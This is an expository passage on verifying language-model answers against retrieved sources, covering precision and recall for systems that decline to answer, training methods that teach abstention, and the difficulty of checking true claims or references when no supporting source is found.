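The result depended on the broad search. When the 70-billion-parameter model read all 200 QAMPARI passages in one prompt, it had 33% precision and 37% recall. The small model with the filter had similar precision and far higher recall, but needed hundreds of calls per question instead of one.

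### When a system may decline to answer

A system that declines every difficult question can have high precision but be of little use. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines precision and recall for a system that answers questions from retrieved passages and delivers an answer only if it predicts that the passages support that answer.

precision = supported answers delivered / all answers delivered

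recall = supported answers delivered / questions that the passages can answer

Recall counts only the questions that the passages can answer, so declining the others does not lower it. Suppose the passages can answer 80 of 100 questions. The generator gives supported answers to 60, and the check accepts 54 of those answers and 6 of the other 40. Precision is 54/60, or 90%, and recall is 54/80, or 67.5%. As with a list of bug reports, recall is the product of t, the share of supported answers that the check accepts (54/60), and the generator's own recall (60/80).

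Filice and colleagues found that checking a finished answer against the passages worked better than checking beforehand whether the passages were sufficient. They also tried a fallback in which the model answered from memory when an answer was rejected. On biomedical questions, only half of which the passages could answer, the fallback raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 10.4% when the check came after answering and by 7.4% when it came before. On two other datasets, where the passages could answer more than 80% of the questions, the fallback gave most models little or no improvement.

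#### Training a model to decline

A model can also learn to decline to answer questions without a separate verifier. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training small open models. The stricter method, knowledge probing, teaches a model to decline questions that it previously answered wrongly. After this training, six of the eight models answered fewer than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, which often require combining facts.

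VeriFY trains a model to check itself as it answers. The model writes an answer, writes and answers a related question, and then uses the result to answer the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it declines to answer. The model is not trained to reproduce any step with a wrong answer, so that it learns to check without learning the mistakes.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on HotpotQA.

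| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 46.7% | 16.3% | 44% |
| Knowledge probing | 15.7% | 8.5% | 75.8% | 65% |
| VeriFY | 30.2% | 23.7% | 46.1% | 56% |

VeriFY removed 3.4 wrong answers for each correct one it lost, compared with 1.8 for knowledge probing, but knowledge probing left far fewer wrong answers. Knowledge probing is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, which may be true of medical advice.

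Training may not be necessary for a model of this size. Altinisik and colleagues also tested the original Gemma-2-9B with a simpler rule, under which the model declined to answer when fewer than half of several new samples agreed with its first answer. Precision was again 56%, and recall was 79%, compared with 81% for VeriFY (both relative to what the original model had answered correctly). However, this rule needs more computation per question, and it led some of the smaller models to decline far too often.

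### True claims with no source

If a search finds no evidence for a claim, the claim may be invented, or it may be true and the search may have missed its source. The verifier has the same input in both cases. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that hallucination detectors often misclassify true statements for this reason. Its method first estimates whether the retrieved text supports a claim, then estimates the claim's accuracy differently depending on the result.

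Insufficient evidence caused most of the lost recall in the experiments on questions with many answers. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues examined 100 correct answers that the filter had removed. They attributed 83% of the losses on QAMPARI and 73% on RoMQA to insufficient evidence, and 12% and 26% to a wrong judgment. F1 was highest with one additional passage per check and lower with more, possibly because irrelevant passages distracted the model.

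Under "discard unless proved", t cannot exceed the share of true claims for which the search finds support. If that share is 70%, even a perfect judge will accept only 70% of true claims. Under "keep unless refuted", the pipeline keeps the other 30%, but it also keeps every fabricated claim that no source contradicts.

Invented references are especially hard to refute because no database lists papers that don't exist. The checker must rely on the absence of a record, which is weak evidence. In the test with three databases, about 5% of real references were missing from all three. If 2% of references were fabricated and all of those were missing too, only about 29% of the missing references would be fabricated.

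A model's memory has similar gaps. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in HALLMARK's main set, most of which date from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Many of the later papers probably appeared after its training data ended.

A team can measure the limit on t before building a verifier by taking 100 true claims of the kind the generator produces and counting how many have a supporting passage among the search results. If the count is low, improving the search will help more than improving the judge. When the search still finds no supporting passage, the pipeline can deliver the claim labeled "no source found", which keeps a true claim available without presenting it as verified.
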